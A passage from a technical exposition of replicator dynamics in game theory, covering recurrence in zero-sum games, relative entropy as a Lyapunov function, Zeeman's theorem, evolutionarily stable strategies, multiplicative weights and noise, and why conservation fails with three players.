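The two ingredients together imply recurrence in every two-player constant-sum game with an interior equilibrium. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove this for a family of learning rules that contains the replicator dynamics. A player in this family chooses the mix that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty for straying from a default mix. Each penalty gives a different rule with its own version of the conserved quantity. Play is recurrent even when the two players use different penalties or one values the stakes more. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) shows that recurrence also holds in some games with many players.

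For one population playing a zero-sum game, Boone and Piliouras prove that interior play is recurrent if and only if the game has an interior equilibrium. Without one, every interior start approaches the edge of the state space. The argument takes one line. Let $p$ be an equilibrium that leaves some strategies unused. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}D(p\,\|\,x)=x\cdot Ax-p\cdot Ax=x\cdot Ap=\sum_a x_a(Ap)_a\ \le\ 0 .$$

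The second equality uses $a_{ij}=-a_{ji}$ twice. The inequality holds because $p$ earns zero against itself and no strategy earns more against $p$. If $p$ is an interior equilibrium, every $(Ap)_a$ is zero, so relative entropy is constant. If the game has no interior equilibrium, we can choose $p$ so that every strategy it leaves out earns less than zero against it. Relative entropy to that $p$ falls as long as any of those strategies survives, so they all die out.

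Boone and Piliouras illustrate this with a fourth move, Fork, added to rock-paper-scissors. Fork loses ten dollars to each of the other three. The only equilibrium is a third each of rock, paper and scissors, and relative entropy to it falls at the rate $10\,x_F$. The ratio of Fork players to everyone else drops by a factor of about 22,000 in each unit of time. What happens next depends on the start:

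- From an equal split of the four moves, relative entropy starts at 0.288. The total fall while Fork dies out is also 0.288, so the population converges to the equilibrium.
- From rock 3/16, paper 5/16, scissors 1/4 and Fork 1/4, relative entropy starts at 0.309. The fall is the same, which leaves 0.0215. The population ends up circling, and each of the three surviving shares swings between about 24 and 43 per cent.

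Fork affects the payoffs of the other three moves equally, so the proportions among them follow ordinary rock-paper-scissors dynamics throughout. In the second case, these proportions start unequal and never even out.

With two players, the summed relative entropy to a suitable equilibrium falls in the same way. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that play approaches the smallest face of the state space that contains all the equilibria, where a face is the set of mixes that leave out certain strategies.

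Every strategy is less likely to survive when the number of strategies is even. An interior equilibrium of a zero-sum table $A$ is a list of positive numbers $p$ with $Ap=0$, which requires the determinant of $A$ to be zero. With an odd number of strategies the determinant is always zero, though the solution may contain negative numbers, as it does for the high, middle and low cards. With an even number the determinant is zero only if the payoffs balance exactly. Knebel, Krueger and colleagues, in *Stability of Zero-Sum Games in Evolutionary Game Theory*, express the conditions for survival using the Pfaffian, a polynomial in the payoffs whose square is the determinant. They also find that in typical games the losing strategies die out exponentially fast, as Fork does.

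### When play repeats exactly

A recurrent trajectory returns close to its starting point but need not reach it again. With three strategies and an interior equilibrium, the trajectory does return exactly, as on the orbit from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Each level set is a closed curve without a rest point, so the population's speed along it stays above some positive value, and the population completes the circuit in finite time.

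Points on different level sets take different times to complete a circuit. Boone and Piliouras simulated rock-paper-scissors from a square of starting points in log-ratio coordinates. By time 225, these differences had stretched the square into a long spiral, although its area had stayed constant.

Even in the plane, recurrence alone does not make every trajectory periodic. Boone and Piliouras construct a flow that moves points in circles around the origin but has one rest point on each circle of whole-number radius. Almost every trajectory is a perfect cycle, so the flow is recurrent, but a trajectory that starts on one of these circles approaches the rest point and never gets past it. In a game, the conserved relative entropy rules this out because it keeps each trajectory on a level set, and a trajectory cannot stop on a level set that has no rest point.

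When two separate players play a three-action game, the two oscillations near an interior equilibrium combine into a path on a doughnut-shaped surface. If the ratio of their frequencies is irrational, the path never closes. Hofbauer explains that farther from the equilibrium most of these surfaces survive in distorted form, generally with chaotic regions between them. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found chaos of this kind numerically in a version of rock-paper-scissors.

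One population with four strategies lies between these cases, since its state space has three dimensions. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, prove that if all four strategies survive, every interior trajectory is either a rest point or a closed orbit. They also give the exact condition for survival. Draw an arrow from each strategy to every strategy that beats it. All four survive if and only if the arrows contain a cycle and the payoffs satisfy

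$$a_{12}a_{34}-a_{13}a_{24}+a_{14}a_{23}=0 .$$

The left side is the Pfaffian. In the earlier ring of four strategies, let the stakes round the ring be $\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\delta$. The condition then reduces to $\alpha\gamma=\beta\delta$, and if one stake changes slightly, some strategy eventually disappears. When the condition holds, the equilibria form a line segment across the state space, and there are five possible patterns of wins and ties:

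| Wins and ties | The two ends of the segment of equilibria |
|---|---|
| Every pair has a winner, and two of the four triples form a rock-paper-scissors cycle | Two mixes of three strategies |
| One pair ties, and two triples form a cycle | Two mixes of three strategies |
| One pair ties, one triple forms a cycle, and so do all four strategies together | One mix of three strategies, and one mix of the tied pair |
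| Rock-paper-scissors plus a strategy that ties with everything | One mix of the three, and the tying strategy alone |
| A ring of four in which opposite strategies tie | One mix of each tied pair |

The proof that orbits are closed uses the fact that each equilibrium $z$ on the segment has its own conserved quantity, $D(z\,\|\,x)$, whose level sets are closed surfaces around $z$, like distorted spheres. Yin and colleagues take two equilibria $z'$ and $z''$ and intersect a level surface of one quantity with a level surface of the other. Two surfaces that cross cleanly meet in closed curves. They could fail to cross cleanly only at a point $x$ where the two functions increase in the same or opposite directions, and the algebra shows that such an $x$ would be a combination of $z'$ and $z''$, and hence an equilibrium. For any non-equilibrium start, $z'$ and $z''$ can be chosen so that the two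 surfaces share no equilibrium, so the trajectory runs around a closed curve that contains none. Nearby starts have nearly the same values of both functions and so stay on nearby curves, which makes the orbit stable.

In the ring with one-dollar stakes, for example, $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$ are both constant. From (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) they equal 0.08 and 0.03. Two numbers with product 0.08 add up to at least 0.566, and two with product 0.03 to at least 0.346. The combined share of strategies 1 and 3 therefore stays between 0.566 and 0.654, and the population reaches both limits twice on each circuit. This requires all four strategies to be present. If strategy 1 is missing at the start, strategy 3 dies out as well, and the population settles on a mix of 2 and 4.

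Counting dimensions shows why the method stops at four strategies. The rank $r$ of an $n\times n$ zero-sum table is always even, and the table has $n-r$ independent solutions of $Az=0$, each with its own conserved quantity. The state space has $n-1$ dimensions, so fixing all of these quantities leaves $r-1$. With three or four strategies and an interior equilibrium, the rank is 2 unless every payoff is zero, which leaves a one-dimensional curve. With five strategies the rank is typically 4, which leaves three dimensions. Yin and colleagues describe the existence of closed orbits beyond four strategies as largely open.

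### Time averages

Although play never settles, its average over time does. Suppose a two-player constant-sum game has an interior equilibrium, and let $\bar y_T$ be player 2's average mix up to time $T$. Integrate the ratio rule for two of player 1's actions, $i$ and $k$, and divide by $T$:

$$\frac1T\left[\log\frac{x_i(T)}{x_k(T)}-\log\frac{x_i(0)}{x_k(0)}\right]=\frac1T\int_0^T\big[(Ay)_i-(Ay)_k\big]\,dt=(A\bar y_T)_i-(A\bar y_T)_k .$$

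The conserved quantity keeps the logarithms on the left bounded, so the left side shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. All of player 1's actions therefore earn the same against the long-run average of player 2's mix. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1's average mix makes player 2 indifferent, so the pair of averages approaches the set of equilibria. If the equilibrium is unique, the averages converge to it.

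The second equality needs payoffs to be linear in the opponent's mix, because only then does the average payoff over time equal the payoff against the average mix. With two opponents, the payoff contains products of their shares, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages.

In matching pennies, the calculation also gives the rate at which the time average converges. Suppose the matcher initially plays heads with probability 0.8 and the mismatcher with probability 0.5. The matcher's log-odds then stay between $-\log 4$ and $\log 4$, so the mismatcher's average probability of heads up to time $T$ is within $0.7/T$ of one half. After 100 units of time, the average is within 0.007 of one half, while the actual probability still swings between 0.2 and 0.8.

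The averages converge even without an interior equilibrium. *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, 2009) starts from exponential weights, under which the probability of action $a$ at time $t$ is proportional to $e^{t\bar U_a}$, where $\bar U_a$ is the action's average payoff so far. As $t$ grows, the exponential magnifies any difference in average payoff, so nearly all the probability goes to the actions that do best against the opponent's average mix. The average mixes therefore always move towards approximate best replies to each other. Up to a shrinking error, they follow the best-response dynamics, which approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game.

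### The attractor of a zero-sum game

An attractor is a set of states that draws in all play starting near it, keeps whatever is inside it and contains no smaller set that does both. Biggar and Shames (2024), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that every two-player zero-sum game has exactly one attractor, and that play from every interior starting point approaches it. They find it using the preference graph, whose nodes are the outcomes of the game. An arrow leads from one outcome to another if a single player can make that switch without lowering their own payoff. Following the arrows eventually leads to a sink component, a group of outcomes that are all reachable from one another and have no arrow leading out. *Preference graphs* (2025) explains that every attractor contains a sink component and that a zero-sum game has only one.

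The attractor consists of all mixes under which only outcomes in the sink component can occur. Their example has these payoffs to player 1, which player 2 pays:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| **b** | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| **c** | 9 | 0 | 10 |

At the outcome (a, a), each player gains by switching to any other strategy, so no arrow leads into it. The other eight outcomes form the sink component, and the attractor is the set of mixes in which at least one player never plays a.

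To prove that play approaches this set, Biggar and Shames show that the total probability of the outcomes in the sink component always rises. With one population, the gains and losses among strategies inside the component cancel out, and every strategy inside beats every strategy outside. For two players, they use a construction by John von Neumann that treats each outcome as a strategy of a single larger population, and a longer argument of the same kind applies.

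The graph records only which of two payoffs is larger, so the attractor depends on the players' preference orders and not on the amounts. The equilibrium does depend on the amounts. In the table above, both players mix b and c equally in equilibrium. If the payoff 3 becomes 5, no preference changes and the attractor stays the same, but player 1 stops playing b and plays a with probability 10/11.

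When a game has an interior equilibrium, the sink component contains every outcome and the attractor is the whole state space, as expected for recurrent play. The result is therefore most informative for games without an interior equilibrium. In those games the attractor can be larger than the face that play approaches, because play may move away from that face before returning for good. In the example, suppose player 2 plays c almost always and player 1 plays b almost always, with a probability of one in a thousand for a and one in a trillion for c. This start is very close to the face on which neither player uses a. Against c, action a earns 3 more than b, and c earns 10 more. But c starts with so little probability that a overtakes b first and for a time has most of player 1's probability. The same excursion occurs from starts arbitrarily close to the face, provided c is rare enough.

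## When does the same function rise or fall steadily instead?

The sum of logarithms is conserved only when gains and losses balance exactly. When the balance is slightly off, the sum rises or falls along trajectories, and in many games it does so steadily enough to be a Lyapunov function.

For one population, the earlier calculation gave the rate $p\cdot Ax-x\cdot Ax$ for any payoff table. Let $z=x-p$ be the population's displacement from an interior equilibrium $p$. The entries of $z$ add up to zero and every strategy earns the same against $p$, so $z\cdot Ap=0$ and

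$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i p_i\log x_i=-\,z\cdot Az .$$

Relative entropy to the equilibrium therefore changes at the rate $z\cdot Az$. In a zero-sum game this rate is zero for every displacement. In other games it may have the same sign for all displacements, or be negative in some directions and positive in others.

### Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes

Suppose the winner receives $w$ and the loser pays $l$, both positive. Each meeting between different moves brings the two players $w-l$ between them, so the population's average payoff is $(w-l)(x_Rx_P+x_Px_S+x_Sx_R)$. The even split earns $(w-l)/3$ against every mix. Let $d^2=\sum_i(x_i-\tfrac13)^2$ be the squared distance from the even split. The three products add up to $\tfrac13-\tfrac12d^2$, and so

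$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac13\sum_i\log x_i=\frac{w-l}{3}-(w-l)\Big(\frac13-\frac{d^2}{2}\Big)=\frac{w-l}{2}\,d^2 .$$

If $w=l$, the mean log share is constant, as before. If $w>l$, it rises everywhere except at the even split, and the population spirals in to that point from every interior start. If $w<l$, it falls, and the population spirals out towards the edge.

With a prize $w$ of two dollars and a loss $l$ of one, a population at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a relative entropy of 0.070, which initially falls at 0.023 per unit of time. Near the even split, relative entropy is about $\tfrac32d^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the even split, and it decays exponentially at the rate $(w-l)/3$. One turn around the even split there takes about 7.3 units of time and leaves 9 per cent of the relative entropy. Even if the prize is only 2 per cent larger than the loss, each turn removes about 7 per cent of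 it.

When $l>w$, the population approaches a heteroclinic cycle, a loop that runs from all rock to all paper to all scissors and back. Suppose almost everyone plays rock and a tiny share $\varepsilon$ plays paper. Paper grows at rate $w$ and takes over after a time of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/w$. Meanwhile, scissors shrinks at rate $l$ to a share of about $\varepsilon^{\,l/w}$. Scissors takes over next, but because it starts from this smaller share, it takes $l/w$ times as long.

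With a prize of one dollar and a loss of two, each stay near a corner lasts about twice as long as the one before, so time averages do not converge. At the end of a long stay near rock, the average mix is about 4/7 rock, 1/7 paper and 2/7 scissors, and the next stay moves it towards paper. Hofbauer and Sigmund call the set of states that the average keeps revisiting the Shapley triangle. Its corners are mixes such as (4/7, 1/7, 2/7), against which two of the moves earn zero.

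### Zeeman's theorem

Zeeman showed in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980) that the sign of a single number still decides the outcome when the stakes differ from one pair of moves to another. Column shifts can always make ties pay zero, and the number is then the determinant of $A$, which equals the product of the three winners' prizes minus the product of the three losers' payments. Every interior trajectory converges to the interior equilibrium if the determinant is positive and circles it if the determinant is zero. If the determinant is negative, every interior trajectory except the equilibrium itself approaches the edge.

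The length of each stay near a corner is the length of the previous one times the ratio of a loss to a prize, so a full turn multiplies it by the product of three such ratios. For equal stakes, *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) gives the condition for the cycle to attract play as $(l/w)^3>1$.

Relative entropy does not always fall steadily when the determinant is positive. Consider these payoffs to the row strategy:

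| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The prizes multiply to 9 and the losses to 2, so every interior trajectory converges to the equilibrium (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). But relative entropy to the equilibrium does not fall steadily along the way. When rock meets paper, the two players together lose a dollar. As a result, at the mix (0.6, 0.15, 0.25), which has more rock and less paper than the equilibrium, relative entropy rises at 0.01 per unit of time. It falls again in other parts of the population's turn around the equilibrium.

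Zeeman's proof uses a function that handles these games too. Let $r_i=x_i/p_i$, and let $b_i$ be suitable positive weights that add up to one. In terms of these ratios his function is

$$V=\frac{\sum_i b_i r_i}{\prod_i r_i^{\,b_i}},$$

a weighted arithmetic mean divided by the geometric mean with the same weights. It equals 1 at the equilibrium and is larger everywhere else. If the weights are the equilibrium shares themselves, the numerator is $\sum_i x_i=1$ and $\log V$ is relative entropy. In the example the weights are 3/11, 5/11 and 3/11. At (0.6, 0.15, 0.25), $\log V$ falls at about 0.0097 while relative entropy rises.

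### Why three strategies have no limit cycles

A limit cycle is a closed orbit with no other closed orbits near it, so neighbouring trajectories spiral towards or away from it. Rock-paper-scissors with pairwise payoffs has no limit cycles, because either the whole interior consists of closed orbits or there are no closed orbits.

When an equilibrium changes from attracting to repelling while play turns around it, a small closed orbit typically appears on one side of the change, in a Hopf bifurcation. In rock-paper-scissors, all the closed orbits instead appear together at the exact point of balance and exist on neither side of it. Taylor and Jonker, relying on computer drawings, had reported a small attracting cycle in a three-strategy game. Zeeman calculated the game's determinant, found it was negative, and concluded that play moves out to the edge.

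He proved that games in the rock-paper-scissors class have no limit cycles and conjectured the same for the other classes. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit a 1981 paper by Hofbauer with the general result that no pairwise game with three strategies has an isolated closed orbit.

Small additions to the equation bring limit cycles back. In *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015), some offspring switch strategy at random. This mutation replenishes rare strategies, which pushes the population inwards near the edge, so a game that would otherwise spiral outwards can settle on a stable cycle. Random fluctuations in the payoffs have a similar effect in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025), where a stable cycle appears once losses exceed prizes. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* obtains limit cycles by making a strategy's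 payoff depend nonlinearly on its own share. *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle* (2023) does so with three-way interactions.

Adding a fourth strategy can also make the function rise. Zeeman takes an example from Sigmund and co-workers in which four chemicals each help the next one in a ring to reproduce. Let strategy $i$ earn 4 against strategy $i+1$ and nothing against the others, and let $y$ be the combined share of the first and third strategies minus that of the second and fourth. The mean of the log shares then rises at the rate $y^2$. This rate is zero on the plane $y=0$, but no trajectory other than the equilibrium can stay there, so all interior trajectories converge to the even split.

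If each strategy also earns $4\varepsilon$ against the strategy opposite, the even split becomes a saddle when $\varepsilon$ is slightly negative, and trajectories near it approach a closed orbit shaped like the seam of a tennis ball. As $\varepsilon$ falls further, this orbit expands towards the loop through the four corners. Zeeman speculated that a chemical clock of this kind might have been the precursor of the first biological clock.

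### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The logarithmic sum has a fixed sign near equilibria that satisfy a condition from biology. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price asked when a population playing $p$ can resist a small group of mutants playing some other mix $q$. Their answer was an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, a mix $p$ with two properties:

- No mix earns more against $p$ than $p$ does.
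- If $q$ earns as much against $p$ as $p$ does, then $p$ earns more against $q$ than $q$ earns against itself.

The theorem that Hofbauer and Sigmund present, from Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund's 1979 note, is that $p$ is an ESS if and only if the product $\prod_i x_i^{p_i}$ is a strict local Lyapunov function. Its logarithm changes at the rate $p\cdot Ax-x\cdot Ax$, so the claim is that $p$ outperforms every nearby population $x$ when playing against $x$. Write a nearby population as $x=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon q$. Then

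$$p\cdot Ax-x\cdot Ax=\varepsilon\Big[(1-\varepsilon)(p\cdot Ap-q\cdot Ap)+\varepsilon\,(p\cdot Aq-q\cdot Aq)\Big].$$

By the first property, the first difference in the bracket is never negative. If it is positive, it outweighs the second for small $\varepsilon$. If it is zero, the second property makes the remaining term positive. The full proof also has to find one neighbourhood of $p$ that works for all $q$ at once, and Zeeman points out that an earlier published proof has a gap at this step.

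When $p$ is interior, every strategy earns the same against it, so $q\cdot Ap=p\cdot Ap$ for every $q$. The rate reduces to $\varepsilon^2(p\cdot Aq-q\cdot Aq)$, whose sign does not depend on $\varepsilon$. An inequality that holds near $p$ therefore holds along the whole line from $p$ to the edge, so the local Lyapunov function is also global. An interior ESS therefore attracts every population that starts in the interior, and the game has no other attractor.

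An equilibrium can attract all interior play without being an ESS. In the table above, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) does so, and relative entropy rises at some states arbitrarily close to it. Mutants who play rock with probability 3/4 and scissors with probability 1/4 earn as much against the equilibrium mix as the residents do. Against other mutants, they earn 0.375 while residents earn 0.3125, so a small group of mutants can spread. The distinction can also change the long-run outcome, as in Zeeman's game with payoff rows (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0). There the even split attracts nearby populations without being an ESS, while a population consisting entirely of the first strategy is an ESS, so the state a population reaches depends on where it starts.

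### Contractive games

An interior ESS requires $z\cdot Az<0$ for every displacement $z$ other than zero. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, extend this condition to payoffs that need not come from pairwise meetings. Let $F(x)$ be the list of payoffs to each strategy when the population is at $x$. They call the game stable, and other authors call it contractive, if

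$$(y-x)\cdot\big(F(y)-F(x)\big)\le 0\qquad\text{for all } x,y .$$

In words, when some members of the population switch strategies, the strategies they leave gain at least as much payoff as the strategies they join. Crowding has this effect, for example when drivers move to a faster road.

In a contractive game, relative entropy to any equilibrium $p$ cannot rise. Its rate of change is $(x-p)\cdot F(x)$, which equals $(x-p)\cdot(F(x)-F(p))+(x-p)\cdot F(p)$. The first term is at most zero because the game is contractive, and the second because no mix does better against $p$ than $p$ itself. If the contractive inequality is strict, the game is strictly stable. Relative entropy then falls strictly away from equilibrium, and play that starts in the interior converges to the only equilibrium. If the inequality always holds with equality, as in every zero-sum game, Hofbauer and Sandholm call the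 game null stable. Rock-paper-scissors is strictly stable when $w>l$, null stable when $w=l$ and neither when $w<l$.

Another example is the war of attrition, in which two animals compete for a resource by waiting. The one prepared to wait longer gets it, and both incur a cost for the time until the other gives up. This game is contractive whatever the value of the resource and however the cost grows with time.

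The strict case cannot occur with separate populations. If two populations interact only with each other, the quantity that must be negative in the strict case consists only of products of their displacements $z_1$ and $z_2$. Replacing $z_1$ by $-z_1$ reverses its sign, so it can be non-positive for all displacements only if it is always zero. Hofbauer and Sandholm extend this argument to any number of populations. Like volume preservation, the argument implies that separate populations have no interior attractor.

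Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes makes this concrete. When two separate players with mixes $x$ and $y$ play it, their summed relative entropy falls at the rate

$$(w-l)\sum_i\big(x_i-\tfrac13\big)\big(y_i-\tfrac13\big).$$

With $w>l$, the sum falls when both players favour the same moves and rises when they favour different ones. In a single population the two mixes are identical, so the expression is a sum of squares and never changes sign.

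Contractive payoffs also help under several other rules for changing strategy, but the Lyapunov function depends on the rule. Under best-response dynamics, for example, the gap between the best payoff and the average payoff shrinks to zero. Moving towards better strategies does not guarantee convergence. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a rule whose direction of change always favours higher payoffs but which produces limit cycles in standard rock-paper-scissors. Zusai (2020), in *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, explains why imitation, on which the replicator dynamics rest, gives a weaker guarantee than rules based on weighing costs and benefits. When a strategy becomes too common, its payoff falls, but imitators also meet it most often, which works against the effect of the lower payoff.

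### Updating in steps

Computers and most human players adjust their mixes in rounds. Under multiplicative weights, a player multiplies the probability of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta u_a}$ after every round and rescales the results to add up to one. Here $u_a$ is the action's expected payoff in that round and $\eta$ is the step size. The player's relative entropy to the equilibrium mix $p$ changes by

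$$\Delta D=\log\sum_a x_a e^{\eta u_a}-\eta\sum_a p_a u_a\ \ge\ \eta\Big(\sum_a x_a u_a-\sum_a p_a u_a\Big).$$

The inequality holds because the exponential function is convex, so the average of $e^{\eta u_a}$ is at least the exponential of the average of $\eta u_a$, with equality only if all the player's actions earn the same. The right side is what the replicator equation would contribute over a time $\eta$ if payoffs and mixes stayed fixed. In a two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, the two players' right sides sum to zero, so the summed relative entropy grows in every round that starts away from equilibrium.

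Relative entropy is a convex function of a player's cumulative payoffs, so the states with relative entropy below a given level form a convex region. The replicator flow follows the edge of that region. An update that takes a straight step in the flow's direction, and corrects its direction only afterward, ends outside the region, where relative entropy is higher.

To leading order, the summed relative entropy grows each round by $\eta^2/2$ times the sum of the two players' payoff variances, each taken across that player's actions. In matching pennies with the matcher at 0.8 and the mismatcher at 0.5, both of the matcher's actions earn zero, while the mismatcher's earn −0.6 and 0.6. With $\eta=0.1$, the summed relative entropy rises from 0.2231 to 0.2249 in one round. A smaller step size slows the growth per unit of time proportionally but does not stop it.

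*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that almost all zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium have starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium from which both players eventually concentrate on a single action each. The theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors, which fails one of its assumptions. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) uses relative entropy to prove that play drifts to the boundary when the updates are random.

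Changing the payoffs used in the update can make relative entropy fall instead of rise. In *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021), each player updates against the opponent's approximate best reply to that player's current mix. Against this reply, the current mix earns at most the value of the game, up to the approximation error, and the equilibrium mix earns at least that value. The term that canceled before is now negative and proportional to $\eta$, while the convexity term is proportional to $\eta^2$. Relative entropy therefore falls in every round until the mixes are close to equilibrium, where the first term becomes as small as the second.

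Optimistic multiplicative weights corrects the update more gently, by counting the latest payoffs twice and subtracting the previous ones. To leading order, the summed relative entropy then falls by as much as it would have risen under the ordinary update. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow* (2026) treats this loss as the dissipation of energy. The loss is proportional to the same variances, which are tiny when each player uses one action almost all the time, so play that comes close to a corner recovers very slowly.

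### Random noise

Noise pushes outwards for the same reason. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, add continuous random shocks to the cumulative payoffs from which players compute their mixes. A convex function of a randomly moving quantity rises on average, since upward moves raise it by more than equal downward moves lower it. If the shocks to each action are independent and have strength $\sigma$, the summed relative entropy in a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium has the average drift

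$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\sum_a x_{ia}(1-x_{ia}),$$

where $x_{ia}$ is player $i$'s probability of action $a$. The drift is positive as long as anyone is mixing. In matching pennies it is $\sigma^2/2$ when both players mix evenly.

Cauvin and colleagues prove that in any game, at any noise level, each player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time and does so infinitely often. In games where noiseless play is recurrent, noisy play leaves every region that stays away from the boundary, and the average time to return is infinite. Noise does not select an equilibrium in a zero-sum game with an isolated interior equilibrium, because the dynamics can converge only to a pure equilibrium and such a game has none.

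*A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* adds noise directly to the replicator equation, in a form that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. In the long run, the players spend almost all their time close to pure outcomes. When the equilibrium is interior, this time is spread over all the pure outcomes. In matching pennies, for example, the players nearly always play heads or tails with near certainty, even though the equilibrium is to mix evenly.

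In a finite population, the random order of births and deaths adds noise. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) examines rock-paper-scissors with a prize of 1 and a loss of $s$. When $s<1$, the payoffs pull an infinite population towards the even split. Below a critical population size, the noise is stronger than this pull, and the population cycles outwards until strategies disappear. The payoffs and the noise therefore push the same function in opposite directions.

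### Growth from the logarithms of probabilities

Changing the growth rule can also preserve the cycles while changing what is conserved. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) keeps the replicator equation but replaces the payoff $\sum_k a_{ik}y_k$ of action $i$ with $\sum_k a_{ik}\log y_k$. It treats each action as a hypothesis about the opponent, and the action's row of payoffs as counts of the behaviour that the hypothesis predicts. The new expression is then a log-likelihood, and the equation is a continuous form of Bayesian updating.

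In matching pennies, let $u$ and $v$ be the two players' log-odds of heads. The equations become exactly

$$\dot u=2v,\qquad \dot v=-2u ,$$

so the conserved quantity is $u^2+v^2$, and the orbits are perfect circles in log-odds coordinates. Every cycle takes $\pi$ units of time, whatever its size. Under the ordinary equation, small cycles take about $2\pi$ and larger ones take longer, without limit as they approach the boundary. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose this difference as a behavioural test of which rule a player follows.

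The summed relative entropy is no longer constant. If the matcher starts at 0.99 and the mismatcher at 0.5, the sum rises from 1.61 to 1.94 over the first eighth of a turn, when the two log-odds become equal. It then falls back to 1.61 and keeps oscillating between these values.

A quantity is still conserved because each player's log-odds change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's log-odds, which preserves area in the plane whatever the payoffs. For two players with two actions each, this guarantees a conserved quantity in every game. If the rate also depends on the player's own log-odds, for example through a tendency to drift back towards even mixing, the circles become spirals.

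Under the new rule, an action with higher payoffs against everything has a lower score against everything, because the logarithm of a probability is negative. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, refusing always earns 5 dollars more than giving. When two populations play each other under the new rule, the log-ratio of refusers to givers falls at a rate of at least 6.9, and both populations end up giving.

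## Why does the proof fail when a third player joins?

The replicator equation still works with three players. *Evolutionary stable strategies and game dynamics for n-person games* (Palm, 1984) extended game dynamics from two-person to n-person games. The flow still preserves volume, so recurrence depends only on play staying away from the edge of the state space. In the two-player case, the sum of the relative entropies is constant, which keeps play away from the edge. With three players, the same calculation leaves a term that does not cancel.

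### The proof repeated

Let $p=(p_1,p_2,p_3)$ be an interior equilibrium of a three-player constant-sum game, let $x_i$ be player $i$'s current mix, and let $L=\sum_i D(p_i\,\|\,x_i)$ be the summed relative entropy. The term $D(p_i\,\|\,x_i)$ changes at the rate $u_i(x)-u_i(p_i,x_{-i})$, which is the current mix's payoff minus the equilibrium mix's payoff against the same opponents. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for their family of learning rules, and it holds for any number of opponents, whatever they do.

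Write $d_i=x_i-p_i$ for player $i$'s deviation from equilibrium. It is a list of numbers that add up to zero. An expected payoff is a sum over outcomes, each weighted by a product of three probabilities, and the same formula works if a deviation takes the place of one or more of the mixes. Since the formula is linear in each mix,

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=u_1(d_1,x_2,x_3)+u_2(x_1,d_2,x_3)+u_3(x_1,x_2,d_3).$$

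The two-player proof used two properties of the game, and both still hold with three players. At the interior equilibrium $p$, all of player $i$'s actions earn the same payoff, so $u_i(d_i,p_{-i})=0$ for any deviation $d_i$, because the entries of a deviation add up to zero. The payoffs also add up to the same number $C$ at every outcome, so $u_1+u_2+u_3$ at any three lists of numbers equals $C$ times the product of the lists' totals. This sum is zero whenever one of the lists is a deviation.

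Now replace each opponent's mix $x_j$ by $p_j+d_j$ and multiply out. Player 1's term becomes

$$u_1(d_1,x_2,x_3)=u_1(d_1,p_2,p_3)+u_1(d_1,d_2,p_3)+u_1(d_1,p_2,d_3)+u_1(d_1,d_2,d_3),$$

and the other two players' terms expand in the same way, which makes twelve terms in all. Indifference removes the three terms with a single deviation. The three terms with three deviations are $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ at $(d_1,d_2,d_3)$, and they cancel because the game is constant-sum.

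Six terms with two deviations are left, and they come in pairs. When players 1 and 2 are the ones deviating, the pair is $u_1(d_1,d_2,p_3)+u_2(d_1,d_2,p_3)$. The constant-sum property says that this pair and $u_3(d_1,d_2,p_3)$ add up to zero, so the pair equals $-u_3(d_1,d_2,p_3)$. Treating the other two pairs alike gives

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\big[u_1(p_1,d_2,d_3)+u_2(d_1,p_2,d_3)+u_3(d_1,d_2,p_3)\big].$$

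With two players, the terms with two deviations are $u_1(d_1,d_2)+u_2(d_1,d_2)$. They include every player's payoff, so they sum to zero.

| Terms with | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| One deviation | Zero by indifference | Zero by indifference |
| Two deviations | Cancel by constant sum | Do not cancel in general |
| Three deviations | Do not occur | Cancel by constant sum |

Boone and Piliouras also start by writing the derivative as the players' total payoff minus what their equilibrium mixes would earn. They then complete the proof using the fact that all payoffs in their games come from pairs of players. The expansion in deviations follows from the definitions by algebra and is not a theorem from their paper.

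The same algebra works with more players. One term remains for each group of deviating players that includes at least two players but not all of them. There are no such groups with two players, three with three, ten with four and 25 with five.

### What the extra term measures

Written out in ordinary mixes, one of the three pieces is

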